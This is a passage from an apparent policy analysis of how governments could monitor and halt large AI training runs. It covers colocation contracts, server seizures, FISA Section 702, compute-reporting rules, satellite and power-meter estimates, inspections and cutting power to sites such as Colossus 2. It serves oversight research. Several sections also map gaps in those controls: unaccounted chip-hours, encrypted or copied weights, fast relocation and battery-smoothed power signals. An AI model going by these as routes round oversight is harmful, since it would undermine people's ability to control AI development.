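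| Ground | Whose terms | Time the tenant gets | What the landlord may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid fees | Equinix | 10 days after notice | Suspend space and services, bar entry, hold the equipment |
| Unpaid fees | Centersquare | Until a second due date in a row has passed | Bar entry, cut outside network links, cut power |
| Danger, or interference with the building or other tenants | Equinix | 1 hour | Take all reasonable steps, including suspending service |
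| Drawing more power than agreed | Verizon | 72 hours | Charge double for the excess, or suspend power |
| Other serious breach | Equinix | 30 days, sometimes up to 60 | End the contract |
| Insolvency | Equinix | None | End the contract |
| Breach of sanctions or export law | Equinix | None | End the contract |

The one-hour rule is the only quick way to cut a tenant's power under Equinix's form. It applies when a tenant creates "a threat to safety" or when its equipment interferes, mechanically or electrically, with the building or the neighbors. The clause gives fire as its example and is written for problems that the tenant can fix within an hour or let Equinix's staff fix. A government lawyer might still argue that a dangerous training run threatens safety, but a landlord that applied the clause to a model's abilities would be taking a legal risk itself. It would also have to restore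 service promptly once the interference stopped.

Governments have more influence over the sanctions clause, because they write the sanctions lists. If the US Treasury listed a foreign developer, Equinix could end the contract the same day by written notice. Sanctions would be a strange way to deal with an American company, and any listing requires a sanctions program that covers the developer.

After a contract ends, the tenant has ten days to remove its machines. Equinix may then ship them back at the tenant's expense or put them in storage. With another 30 days' notice, it may sell them and keep the proceeds. Ending a contract therefore stops the run, but it normally releases the chips to the developer, who can plug them in elsewhere. Equinix can hold on to them only under the clause on unpaid fees.

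Large tenants have probably negotiated different terms. A customer's own agreement overrides Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) wherever the two conflict. Equinix now sells colocation under "Universal Terms", with supplements for each product and country.

### What a government order changes

AWS's standard agreement lets it cut a customer off at a government's request, but Equinix's form agreement has no equivalent clause. It refers to government orders in only two places. One lets Equinix disclose confidential information when a law or an order requires it, and the other frees either side from liability for a failure that results from a law, order or other official action beyond that side's reasonable control.

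Under that second provision, a tenant has no claim for the outage if a court orders Equinix to switch off the tenant's cage. But if an official only asks by phone, Equinix can refuse, so the outage is hardly beyond its control and the tenant could sue. A landlord's lawyers would therefore presumably want a written order.

A landlord ordinarily owes its tenant little for an outage. Equinix credits the tenant a thirtieth of the month's power charge for the affected cabinets, plus another thirtieth for each full hour the outage lasts beyond the permitted seconds. The credits reach a whole month's power charge after 29 hours. Equinix caps them at the monthly charge for the space or service, and they are the tenant's only remedy for a missed service target. Digital Realty also gives credits for outages, but withholds them when the tenant has broken its terms or its acceptable-use policy. A landlord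 that deliberately cut power with no basis in the contract might face much larger claims, since a court could treat the cut as something other than a missed service target.

None of this obliges a landlord to do anything. That takes an order, such as a search warrant, which requires the landlord to let agents in.

### What a landlord can see

A landlord knows how much electricity each tenant uses because it has to bill for it. Equinix's *IBX Policies* cover how it measures metered power. Equinix also monitors temperature and humidity, films the entrances, and controls access with card and fingerprint readers. Tenants schedule equipment deliveries through its customer portal. An investigator could use these records to learn when a cluster arrived, who installed it, and when it began running heavy workloads.

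A landlord can roughly estimate how many chips a tenant has from the power they draw. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.23 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent at Colossus 1 and about 0.85 at Colossus 2, which has newer chips. At those rates, a tenant drawing a steady 20 megawatts could have the computing capacity of about 16,000 to 23,500 H100s, depending on its chips. Delivery records would narrow that range.

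Equinix does not monitor its tenants' equipment or the traffic on cross connects, and its contract form has the customer acknowledge that Equinix does not access, monitor or process the customer's data. It knows which cage and carrier a cable connects, but not what passes through the cable. So it could not tell a government whether the 20 MW was being used to train a new model or to answer questions from users of an old one.

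The landlord may not know whose work runs on a tenant's machines. A tenant needs Equinix's consent to pass its space on to someone else, but a cloud company's customers log in remotely and never occupy the space, so the landlord has no reason to know their names. Requiring the chips' owners to report who uses them might supply this information.

### Taking too many machines

American police have taken servers out of rented space several times, and they have tended to take too many. In April 2009, FBI agents investigating phone companies' complaints of unpaid bills raided Core IP Networks, a Dallas company that housed servers for other businesses. Core IP's chief executive, Matthew Simpson, wrote that nearly 50 businesses had lost access to their email and data. One of them, Liquid Motors, which supplied software to car dealers, asked a federal court to make the FBI return its servers. The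 judge refused, but the FBI promised to copy the company's data for it.

In June 2011, the FBI took equipment from a data center in Reston, Virginia, where the Swiss hosting company DigitalOne leased space. DigitalOne's chief executive, Sergej Ostroumow, told *The New York Times* that the FBI was interested in one of the company's clients but took three enclosures of equipment, which served "tens of clients". DigitalOne had nobody on site that night, and its staff spent hours treating the outage as a technical fault. They got the name of the agent in charge from the landlord.

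In both raids the FBI could easily stop all the work on the machines, but it could not stop only certain clients' work. A landlord can lead agents to the right tenant's cage, but only the tenant has the list that matches servers to clients, and in Reston the tenant was asleep or abroad. The agents also had some reason to distrust such a list, since a suspect who runs a data center can put files on anyone's machine.

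An AI developer with its own cage poses less of a problem, since everything in the cage belongs to one company. But agents would have trouble removing the machines as evidence. At 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill almost 1,400 racks, each weighing well over a ton. For a cluster of that size, agents would more likely lock the doors and have the landlord cut the power at the breakers.

Seizing the disks may not give the FBI the weights, either. If the developer has encrypted the weights and keeps the keys elsewhere, agents will not be able to read them. The developer may also have another copy.

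### Keeping the machines off

In January 2012 American prosecutors charged the file-storage company Megaupload with criminal copyright infringement and froze its assets. Megaupload had rented 1,103 servers from Carpathia Hosting in Virginia. Carpathia owned the servers, so it was closer to a bare-metal provider than a landlord, but it said it had never had access to their contents.

The FBI copied some of the data and then released the servers, which Megaupload could no longer pay for. Carpathia told the court in March 2012 that keeping them was costing it $9,000 a day, and asked for permission to delete the data or hand it over. Megaupload wanted the files for its defense, some users wanted their own files back, and the film studios did not want Megaupload to have the files. Carpathia eventually put the servers in storage. Three years later, the company that had bought Carpathia was still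 asking the court what to do with them.

The freeze stopped the service and kept it from resuming, without help from the people who administered its software. A freeze would also work against a colocation tenant. A developer with frozen accounts soon misses a payment, and Equinix's form contract lets the landlord suspend service and keep the machines in the building starting ten days after it gives notice. This is much slower than a shutdown order, but it also lets the landlord hold the chips, which the developer would keep after a power cut.

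The data was handled in a much less orderly way. In the Netherlands, investigators took 60 servers that Megaupload owned but left the hosting company LeaseWeb with 630 that it had rented to Megaupload. LeaseWeb kept those for a year, heard from nobody, and wiped them in February 2013. If the disks had held the weights of a dangerous model, a hosting company in Virginia would have been left with them in a locked warehouse, while LeaseWeb would have erased those in the Netherlands for commercial reasons. An order to stop a run needs to specify who keeps the disks and who pays.

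Landlords also find it hard to stop a determined tenant from leaving. Twitter, now X, rented space in Sacramento from the Japanese company NTT, and by late 2022 Elon Musk wanted to close the site. Walter Isaacson recounts in his 2023 biography *Elon Musk* that Twitter's managers expected the move to take six to nine months. Musk arrived just before Christmas, pried open a floor panel and unplugged a rack himself. After his team had loaded four racks onto a truck, NTT's executives ordered them to stop. Musk argued, agreed to pause over Christmas, and then resumed. His team moved more than 700 racks in three days, compared with the building's previous record of 30 in a month.

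At 72 chips each, 700 racks would hold about 50,000 chips. Liquid-cooled racks take longer to disconnect, and a developer would need another site with enough power for them. Even so, a government that relied on a landlord to keep a cluster in place would have days at most to get a court order and guards. NTT's staff could have locked the doors, but they seem to have been unwilling to confront a customer, and it isn't clear that their contract entitled them to lock one out.

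The move left Twitter's service unstable for about two months, and Musk told Isaacson that closing the Sacramento site so abruptly had been a mistake, because the software contained some 70,000 references to it. A training run is easier to move than a social network because it can restart from a checkpoint, but software written for a particular building can still delay its owner by weeks.

### A fire at one of several sites

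In May 2025, batteries caught fire in a Digital Realty building that X leased in Hillsboro, Oregon, and firefighters worked there for hours. X reported a data center outage the same day. Some users still had problems the next day, but most of the service stayed up.

The fire is a fair test of what losing a landlord's building does on its own, because nobody was trying to control X. X had other sites and kept running with some damage. A training run confined to Hillsboro would have stopped completely, while one spread over several buildings, as at Meta, might only have slowed down. A government with only Digital Realty's cooperation could have disrupted X no more than the fire did.

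### Whether a landlord has to help

American courts can compel landlords to help in some investigations. The federal wiretap statute lets a judge order a "landlord, custodian or other person" to give agents the help they need for an interception. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which covers spying on foreign powers and their agents inside the United States, has a similar provision. Under both laws, a judge normally approves surveillance of a particular target first.

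Courts can also use the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets them issue orders in support of their other orders. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a phone company lend the FBI lines for recording the numbers a gambling operation dialed. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how burdensome the help would be, and whether the FBI could manage without it. A colocation landlord would have trouble resisting on those grounds, since it supplies the machines' power and can open a breaker in a minute. But the Act only supports orders that the court already has the authority to make, so it doesn't let a judge halt a lawful training run.

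There is less agreement about surveillance without a judge's approval of each target, which Congress authorized in 2008 in Section 702 of FISA to collect the messages of foreigners abroad. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), on the news site anoni.net. The surveillance court approved the government's general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the government could then direct an "electronic communication service provider" to help collect the messages. The dispute over data centers was about who counts as such a provider.

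### The company that was outside the definition

In 2022 a company whose name is secret asked the surveillance court to modify a Section 702 directive it had received. NCJA, an association of criminal justice agencies, carried a report in which unnamed sources described the disputed service as a data center service. According to The Intercept (2024), Senator Chris Van Hollen later told the Senate that the company was a data center. It is not publicly known whether the company rented space, as Equinix does, or offered something else.

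The company sold two kinds of service and objected to the directive for only one of them, as the national security blog emptywheel explains in *FISC Rules that [Redacted] Is Not Subject to FISA 702*. It did not dispute that it was a provider for the other, but the government wanted to treat it as a provider for both.

Judge Rudolph Contreras sided with the company. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2022) considers each service separately, because earlier courts had held that a company can be a communication provider when it runs email but not when it does something else. He then examined the two parts of the definition that the government relied on.

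One definition covered any service that gives its users "the ability to send or receive" electronic communications. The company's customers could do that, but the judge concluded that the disputed service did not give them that ability. He compared the case to earlier decisions about phones. A phone lets its owner use a communication service, but the phone company provides that service.

As a fallback, the government relied on a clause covering "any other communication service provider who has access" to communications in transit or in storage. It argued that "access", in its everyday meaning, includes being able to get at something without having done so. Contreras thought the word might sometimes mean that, but decided he didn't need to settle it. Because the clause followed a list of phone carriers, messaging providers and remote computing services, he read it as covering similar businesses,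 and he found that this company also lacked the necessary access to communications. Congress had used broader language elsewhere when it wanted to compel a wider range of people, and he wrote that the government should go to Congress if it needed more.

He therefore narrowed the directive and left it in force for the company's other service. The government appealed and lost in 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published both rulings, with many passages blacked out, in *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion*.

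The same logic applies well to a colocation landlord, who supplies power, cooling and a locked room while the tenant supplies everything that sends messages. The definition as it stood in 2022 would probably not have covered a landlord that sold only space. If the landlord also sold internet connections, the definition could have covered that part of its business.

### From access to communications to access to equipment

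The government took the judge's advice, and in April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which added a new kind of provider. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the change. A company now qualified as a provider if it offered any service and had access to equipment "that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. Congress exempted hotels and similar public accommodations, homes, community facilities and restaurants. It also added "custodian" to the list of employees and agents whom the government could direct.

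A colocation landlord almost certainly fits that wording, because its technicians have physical access to the servers, and AI servers can store messages as other servers can. Equinix's contract clause denying any access to customer data would no longer help much, because the new test is based on access to the equipment.

Many other businesses also fit the new definition. The Intercept reported fears that the government could enlist any commercial landlord, and even the cleaners at a newspaper. Goitein (2026), a critic of the program at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress in January that the law reached "a dizzying range" of American companies and organizations. The Justice Department promised to use the definition only for the type of company in the court case. According to the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024),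 the Senate intelligence committee understood this to mean an "extremely small" number of technology companies, with a report to Congress every six months. Senator Ron Wyden replied that such a commitment would not bind even the administration that made it. An attempt to write the limit into law failed in December 2024.

The government may use the law much more narrowly than its text allows. A landlord that received a directive could challenge it in the surveillance court, as the company did in 2022, but the government would have the stronger argument this time.

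### Section 702 in December 2026

Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026, and the new definition of a provider expired with it. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), directives issued before the lapse remain in effect until they expire, and the surveillance court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order to comply. The court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, which ends on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

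After that, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target, unless Congress acts. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an effort to renew the program through the annual defense bill. Congress had not renewed it by December 4. The bills already introduced differ in how they would affect landlords. One would restore Section 702 unchanged, including the equipment test, while another would narrow the definition of a provider and require a warrant for searching Americans' messages.

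### Why the distinction matters for a shutdown

None of these versions of Section 702 would help a government stop a training run, because the law concerns the interception of communications. The 2022 directive required the company to assist with "a minimum of interference" to the services it provided to the targets, which is the opposite of switching off a customer's servers.

The court case is still useful because it separates access to data from access to equipment. A managed-cloud provider usually has both, but a colocation landlord has only access to the equipment. This made the landlord nearly useless for surveillance until Congress changed the definition. Even now, the landlord may be able to do little more than let someone in to attach a device, particularly if the tenant encrypts its traffic.

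A shutdown depends on control of the equipment. A law that let a government order a landlord to cut the power to a cage would therefore have to cover the companies with that control, since a duty limited to companies with access to a customer's data or workloads would miss Equinix and Digital Realty. The law would also have to specify what the landlord must report, because a landlord can confirm that a cage has no power, but not that the run has stopped everywhere or that no copy of the weights left the building before the power was cut.

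## What a government can know without a cloud operator's records

A cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it can estimate how much computation each customer has done. At full speed, an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. If a customer rents 50,000 of them for 30 days, or 36 million chip-hours, and they average 40% of full speed, they perform about 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for models at that amount of training computation. The provider could therefore infer from its billing records that the customer could have trained a model large enough to report.

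At a developer-run site, no cloud operator sends this bill. The developer has the same figures in its own software, but a government has to get them from the developer or estimate them from outside.

### Rules for companies that sell computing

"Know your customer" rules require a business to check whom it is serving. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies check customers who use more than a set amount of computation and report the high-risk ones. They said the scheme might be extended to companies that supply their own computing, but that this needed more research. At the time, they thought most developers would find it impractical to build their own data centers.

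Heim and Egan write in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023) that a cloud provider keeps control of a rented chip, but that nobody can monitor or change the use of a chip after its sale. They were writing about exports to China, but the comparison also applies to Colossus 2 in Memphis. Nvidia may know how many chips it sold for the site, but it can't learn from the sale what they are computing.

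The Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required these companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained models that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have given the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses.

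Lu (2025) points out in *Compute Monitoring* that the draft did not specify how anyone would determine what a model could do. A provider might have to look inside the customer's data, and Lu argues that forcing it to do so could be an unconstitutional search, particularly if the customer had encrypted the data. She considers it much safer legally to require objective figures, such as processing power or the length of a run.

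The rule does not appear to have taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A House draft from January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have ordered the department to require the same identity checks, which suggests they were not already required. That month the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which according to Baker McKenzie would let the government extend export controls to chips that foreigners use remotely. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) describes the bill as still moving through Congress in late July.

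All these measures concern foreign customers, so none would tell the government about an American company's training run, even on rented machines. An investigator can demand a cloud company's records in a particular case, but no rule seems to require the company to send them to the government routinely. So when an American developer trains without a cloud company, the government loses a place to look for evidence but doesn't lose any regular reports.

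### Rules for whoever has the machines

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) also required companies, individuals and other organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster" to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. The duty applied whether or not they sold anything.

Until the Commerce Department chose its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 2.2 × 10²¹ eight-bit operations per second, about 22 times the threshold.

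The order did not specify the size of the numbers in those operations. Nvidia's chips perform about half as many sixteen-bit operations per second as eight-bit ones, so Colossus 2 was about 11 times the threshold when counted in sixteen-bit operations. The threshold equals roughly 50,000 H100s if eight-bit operations are counted and 100,000 if sixteen-bit operations are. Colossus 2 would have exceeded it either way, but the choice could have decided whether a smaller developer had to report.

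This duty suits developer-run sites because it falls on whoever possesses the hardware. SpaceX would have reported Colossus, and Oracle would have reported Abilene. A colocation tenant would have reported its own machines, since it possesses them in the ordinary sense even though they sit in the landlord's building. A lender with legal title to some of the chips might have had to report them too, but duplicate reports are easy to match.

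A cluster report gives only the machine's capacity. The same section separately required developers of powerful models to describe their current and planned training, say who held the weights, and hand over safety test results. Together the two requirements would have given the government much of what a cloud company knows and some things it doesn't, such as the purpose of a training run, though all of it would have come from the developer.

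In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to email it every quarter about large clusters and training runs, including those planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to exceed the reporting thresholds.

The advance notice was important because large clusters are fast. If all of Colossus 2 trained one model at 40% of full speed, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 32 hours. A report covering only the previous quarter could arrive long after the run had finished.

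The draft also changed the definition of a cluster, raising the required network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. The new wording could have covered a cluster spread over several buildings, like the one Meta's engineers designed for, if the links between the buildings were fast enough.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule. By then, the government had conducted one mandatory survey of developers, in January 2024.

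### What an owner has to report today

No U.S. federal rule now seems to require companies to report a cluster because of its computing capacity. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to list their clusters. The newer federal proposals are mostly about electricity.

On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of every data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses and did not state in its notice whether answering would be mandatory. In April, EIA's administrator had described the agency's voluntary pilot studies as a step toward a mandatory national survey.

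Even a mandatory survey would do little to help a government find a training run. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) would collect the answers under a 2018 confidentiality law that restricts them to statistical purposes. EIA would publish only totals, and the law would bar it from giving a developer's answers to officials who wanted to stop that developer's work.

Other proposals start at 50 MW. A bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centers above that size to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, proposed a registry of large power users in July, according to Aton's *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (2026). Federal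 regulators have since approved a requirement that utilities list customers of 50 MW or more, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). According to the same report, Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would add computing sites to an existing EIA form.

By coincidence, 50 MW is close to Biden's computing threshold. At the power per chip that Epoch AI's figures imply for the two Colossus sites, 50 MW of IT power can run between 41,000 and 59,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.8 to 1.2 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations per second. A utility's list of its largest customers could therefore partly replace the old cluster reports. The list would miss sites that generate their own power, as Colossus 2 can, unless someone also asked about on-site generation, as EIA's pilots did.

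The EU regulates the model and the building separately. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model offered in the EU passes 10²⁵ training operations, wherever it was trained. A 2024 regulation requires operators of EU data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their capacity and energy use each year. Neither rule requires anyone to report which cluster is training which model.

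China makes companies register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public, which identifies the service but not the cluster. Lu found only policy discussions suggesting that China might adopt rules based on computing power. Chinese officials may not need such a rule, since the state owns the main grid companies and can probably ask them directly.

| Rule or proposal | Who reports | Threshold | What the government learns | Status |
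|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on clusters | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses one | 10²⁰ operations per second, about 50,000 H100s | Location and computing capacity | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department's cloud rule | Cloud company | Large training run by a foreign customer | Customer's identity, existence of the run | Proposed January 2024 |
| EIA survey | Data center | 1 MW, about 800 to 1,200 H100s | Yearly energy use, site details | Proposed November 2026 |
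| Barragán and Beyer's bill | AI data center | 50 MW, about 41,000 to 59,000 H100s | Environmental footprint | Bill |
| Large-load registry | Utility | 50 MW | Which customers use the most power | Approved, according to 商傳媒 |
| EU AI Act | Developer | 10²⁵ operations of training | Existence of the model | In force |
| EU data center rules | Data center operator | 0.5 MW, about 400 to 600 H100s | Capacity, yearly energy use | In force |

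### Measuring Colossus 2 from outside

Outside observers can use satellite images to check a developer's report, or to estimate how many chips a site holds without one. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and large data centers release that heat through outdoor fans and chillers that satellites can photograph. An analyst counts these units and estimates how much heat each can remove, which gives a rough limit on the site's IT power. Dividing that limit by the power each chip needs gives a rough limit on the number of chips.

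At Colossus 2, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in September 2025 and estimated that they could support 200 MW. By October 19 the gas turbines looked connected. SpaceX's prospectus later described a first cluster of about 110,000 chips with 210 MW of "compute power", which is close to the chiller-based estimate. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the chip servers alone. Its own figure for IT power at that stage is 239 MW, or 14% more, presumably because it includes network switches and storage.

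The prospectus lists two more additions, bringing the total to at least 440,000 chips and 830 MW. Epoch AI's estimate of 946 MW is again 14% higher. So the headline figure seems to come from SpaceX's own numbers, while the images show when each part was ready and whether those numbers are plausible.

The images suggest the estimate is slightly high, since the visible cooling could support only about 850 MW. A data center can't run for long if it produces more heat than it can remove. Either the chillers are more powerful than Epoch AI assumes, or the chips rarely all run at full power, or the true figure is nearer 850 MW.

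Mistaking the type of chip would cause a larger error. If Colossus 2 had the same mix of chips as Colossus 1, 946 MW would run about 770,000 H100-equivalents, 31% fewer than Epoch AI's figure of 1,112,000. SpaceX named its chips because it was selling shares to the public. If a private company published nothing, an analyst would have to work out the chip type from delivery dates, suppliers' announcements or leaks.

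Such errors don't affect whether a site this large passes a threshold, since even 770,000 H100-equivalents is 15 times Biden's limit. But a site with 43 to 62 MW of IT power could be above or below the limit, depending on its chips.

Permits and utility documents can help a government assess sites that are still under construction. An air permit can list generators before they arrive, and Epoch AI's sources for Colossus 2 include a notice from the Memphis utility about requests for power. Forecasts are less reliable, though. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW early in 2027, but the cooling it can see or predict from the building plans would support only about 1,390 MW. It assumes that SpaceX could bring in mobile coolers for the rest.

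### What electricity readings add

Officials can work out the most power a site could use from its cooling equipment and measure its actual use with a meter. They could use hourly meter readings to tell when a cluster started heavy work, whether it sat idle, and whether it stopped after a shutdown order.

Annual electricity totals would not distinguish a cluster that draws 100 MW for 90 days and then shuts down from one that draws about 25 MW all year, because both use about 216,000 megawatt-hours. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office sent a letter asking the Energy Information Administration (EIA) to collect hourly and peak figures from large users as well as annual ones. Where a site runs on its own gas plant, the hourly readings would be on the developer's meters, though the pipeline company would know how much gas it had delivered.

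Hourly or faster power readings might also give some idea of the type of work. In training, thousands of chips work in lockstep, so their power use can rise and fall together within seconds. A chatbot's power use follows its users' daily schedule. But batteries smooth out the fast swings, and Colossus 2 has a large battery facility. A developer can also flatten the daily pattern by running other jobs in quiet hours. And some training now consists largely of having the model write answers and then grading them, so the chips spend much of the time doing the same work as when they serve users.

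Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that classifying work by its power use would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to hide that work. They think it might be feasible if inspectors could see the code for a while, since they could then learn what each kind of work looks like on that cluster. Work by a company that isn't hiding anything would be easier to classify, but a government could also more easily ask that company what it is running.

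Even a perfect reading of a site's power data would not identify the model running there. When Anthropic took over the computing at Colossus 1, the public learned of it from the companies. Satellite images of the cooling equipment would not have revealed the change, and a power meter might have recorded a new daily pattern but would not have identified the model as Claude.

### What inspectors could find out

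Inspectors could start by counting the chips. Scher and Thiergart say governments could do this immediately by sending people into data centers and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. This would remove the uncertainty about chip types. It would also help where satellite images fall short, because a developer could spread a run over many smaller sites that nobody thinks to photograph.

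Finding out what the chips had been doing would take more work. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which the developer keeps a register of every job and inspectors check it, partly by rerunning parts of some jobs in a data center that both sides trust. If the confirmed jobs account for almost all the chip-hours, too few are left for a secret training run.

At the largest sites, inspectors would have to account for very nearly all chip-hours. The 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 provide about 317 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirmed 95% of them, the remaining 16 million would still allow about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% of full speed, so a developer could hide the training of a model above Biden's reporting threshold.

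Inspectors could avoid some of this accounting at a site that is only supposed to serve users. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between small groups of chips (128 per group, for example) so that each group can send out text but can't exchange the much larger amounts of data that a big training run needs. Inspectors would then check the cables and switches without needing to see any code. This wouldn't work at a site where the developer is allowed to train some models but not others.

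Scher and Thiergart were considering treaties between rival states. A government inspecting a company on its own territory has an easier task, because it can question employees under oath and punish false records. The Defense Production Act, the basis for Biden's reporting rules, lets the government inspect a company's records and its "premises or property", but only for the Act's own purposes and while Congress keeps that part in force. Six large companies agreed in 2026, under a White House accord, to hire outside auditors, who might do some of the same checking.

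Interviews and whistleblowers probably require fewer resources than any other source. An engineer who works on a training run knows which model is being trained, which machines it uses and where the checkpoints go, and could explain this in a few minutes. Satellite images would not show these details, even over a year.

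## Cutting off the electricity

A government that knows where a training run is taking place can try to stop it by cutting off the site's electricity. It would have to interrupt every source, and a large site often has its own power plant as well as a grid connection. It would also need legal authority. American emergency powers over electricity and gas exist mainly to deal with shortages, and none clearly lets an official cut off power to a data center because of the model it is training.

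### From the grid or the pipeline to the chips

Grid electricity reaches a data center through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage and circuit breakers can disconnect the site. On-site turbines burn gas from a pipeline and feed the same internal cables. If either supply fails, batteries take over within a fraction of a second. Backup generators, which usually burn diesel, can then start up if the site has them.

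| Point in the supply | Who can interrupt it | On what authority | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid line and substation | The utility, or the site's operator | Grid emergency, unpaid bills, court order | Seconds |
| Gas pipeline | The pipeline company or local gas utility | Gas shortage, contract, court order | Probably minutes after a valve closes |
| On-site turbines | Whoever runs them, perhaps a rental company | Own decision, contract, court order | Minutes |
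| Batteries | The site's operator | Own decision, court order | Seconds on site, otherwise when they run down |
| Backup generators | The site's operator | Own decision, court order | Minutes on site, otherwise when the fuel runs out |

The times cover only the equipment, and getting the authority to use it usually takes longer. A utility can open its breaker from a control room without help from the site. Utilities already prepare to do this. A national reliability standard, quoted in the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), requires grid operators to plan for disconnecting customers in an emergency.

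The batteries and generators belong to the site, and no utility can switch them off. To shut them down, an official has to persuade the operator to do it or send someone onto the site.

### A hypothetical campus with two supplies

Suppose a campus needs 500 MW. It takes 200 MW from the grid, can generate 350 MW from gas, and has batteries that store 300 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough to supply 300 MW for one hour.

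| Supply lost | Power left | Shortfall | How long the batteries cover it | Share of the load that continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 350 MW | 150 MW | 300 ÷ 150 = 2 hours | 70% |
| Gas | 200 MW | 300 MW | 300 ÷ 300 = 1 hour | 40% |
| Both | None | 500 MW | 300 ÷ 500 = 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes | None |

A government that could cut only the grid connection would therefore see no effect for two hours, and after that the campus would still have most of its power. To shut the campus down completely, the government would also need to cut the gas.

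This simplified example assumes that the batteries start full and lose no energy, the load stays constant, all the turbines keep working without the grid, the campus has no diesel generators, and the operator does nothing to save power. If the operator switched off half the chips as soon as both supplies failed, the batteries would last 72 minutes.

The most important assumption is that the batteries can deliver 500 MW at once. Batteries are limited in power as well as in stored energy. If they held the same 300 MWh but could deliver no more than 120 MW, losing both supplies would immediately cut the campus to 24% of its load, though the batteries would then last two and a half hours.

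### What feeds Colossus and Abilene

The three sites in the earlier ownership table have very different power supplies. The next table compares the capacity of those supplies with the power each site probably needs at full load. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a data center's total power at around 1.3 times its IT power, and the second column applies that factor to Epoch AI's latest estimates. The last two columns ignore batteries.

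| Site | Power needed | Grid supply | On-site gas | Share left without the grid | Share left without gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 440 MW | 300 MW | 198 MW | 45% | 68% |
| Colossus 2 | 1,230 MW | None | 1,300 MW | 100% | None |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,070 MW | Up to 1,200 MW | 360 MW | 34% | 100% |

The figures for the two Colossus sites come from Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, which is based partly on satellite images from May 2026. Colossus 1 had 150 MW of grid power and had requested another 150 MW, according to a 2025 utility document. Cleanview believes a second substation has since supplied the additional power. Twelve gas turbines remain, down from a peak of 35. The site also has Tesla batteries, but Cleanview gives their capacity as about 120 MW in one place and 324 MW in another.

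Colossus 1 needs both supplies to run at full load, so it is the closest of the three to the hypothetical campus. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) supplies its grid power through the city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. Officials would be dealing with public bodies, and the city utility may be able to cut the gas as well as the electricity.

Colossus 2 had no utility power in May, so a utility could not shut it down by disconnecting it. About 59 trailer-mounted or semi-permanent turbines at a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, sent electricity across the state line to the chips in Memphis. Cutting off the electricity would require stopping the gas supply, shutting down the turbines or disconnecting the lines between the two states. The company told a court in 2026 that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines, whose air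 permits are the subject of a lawsuit.

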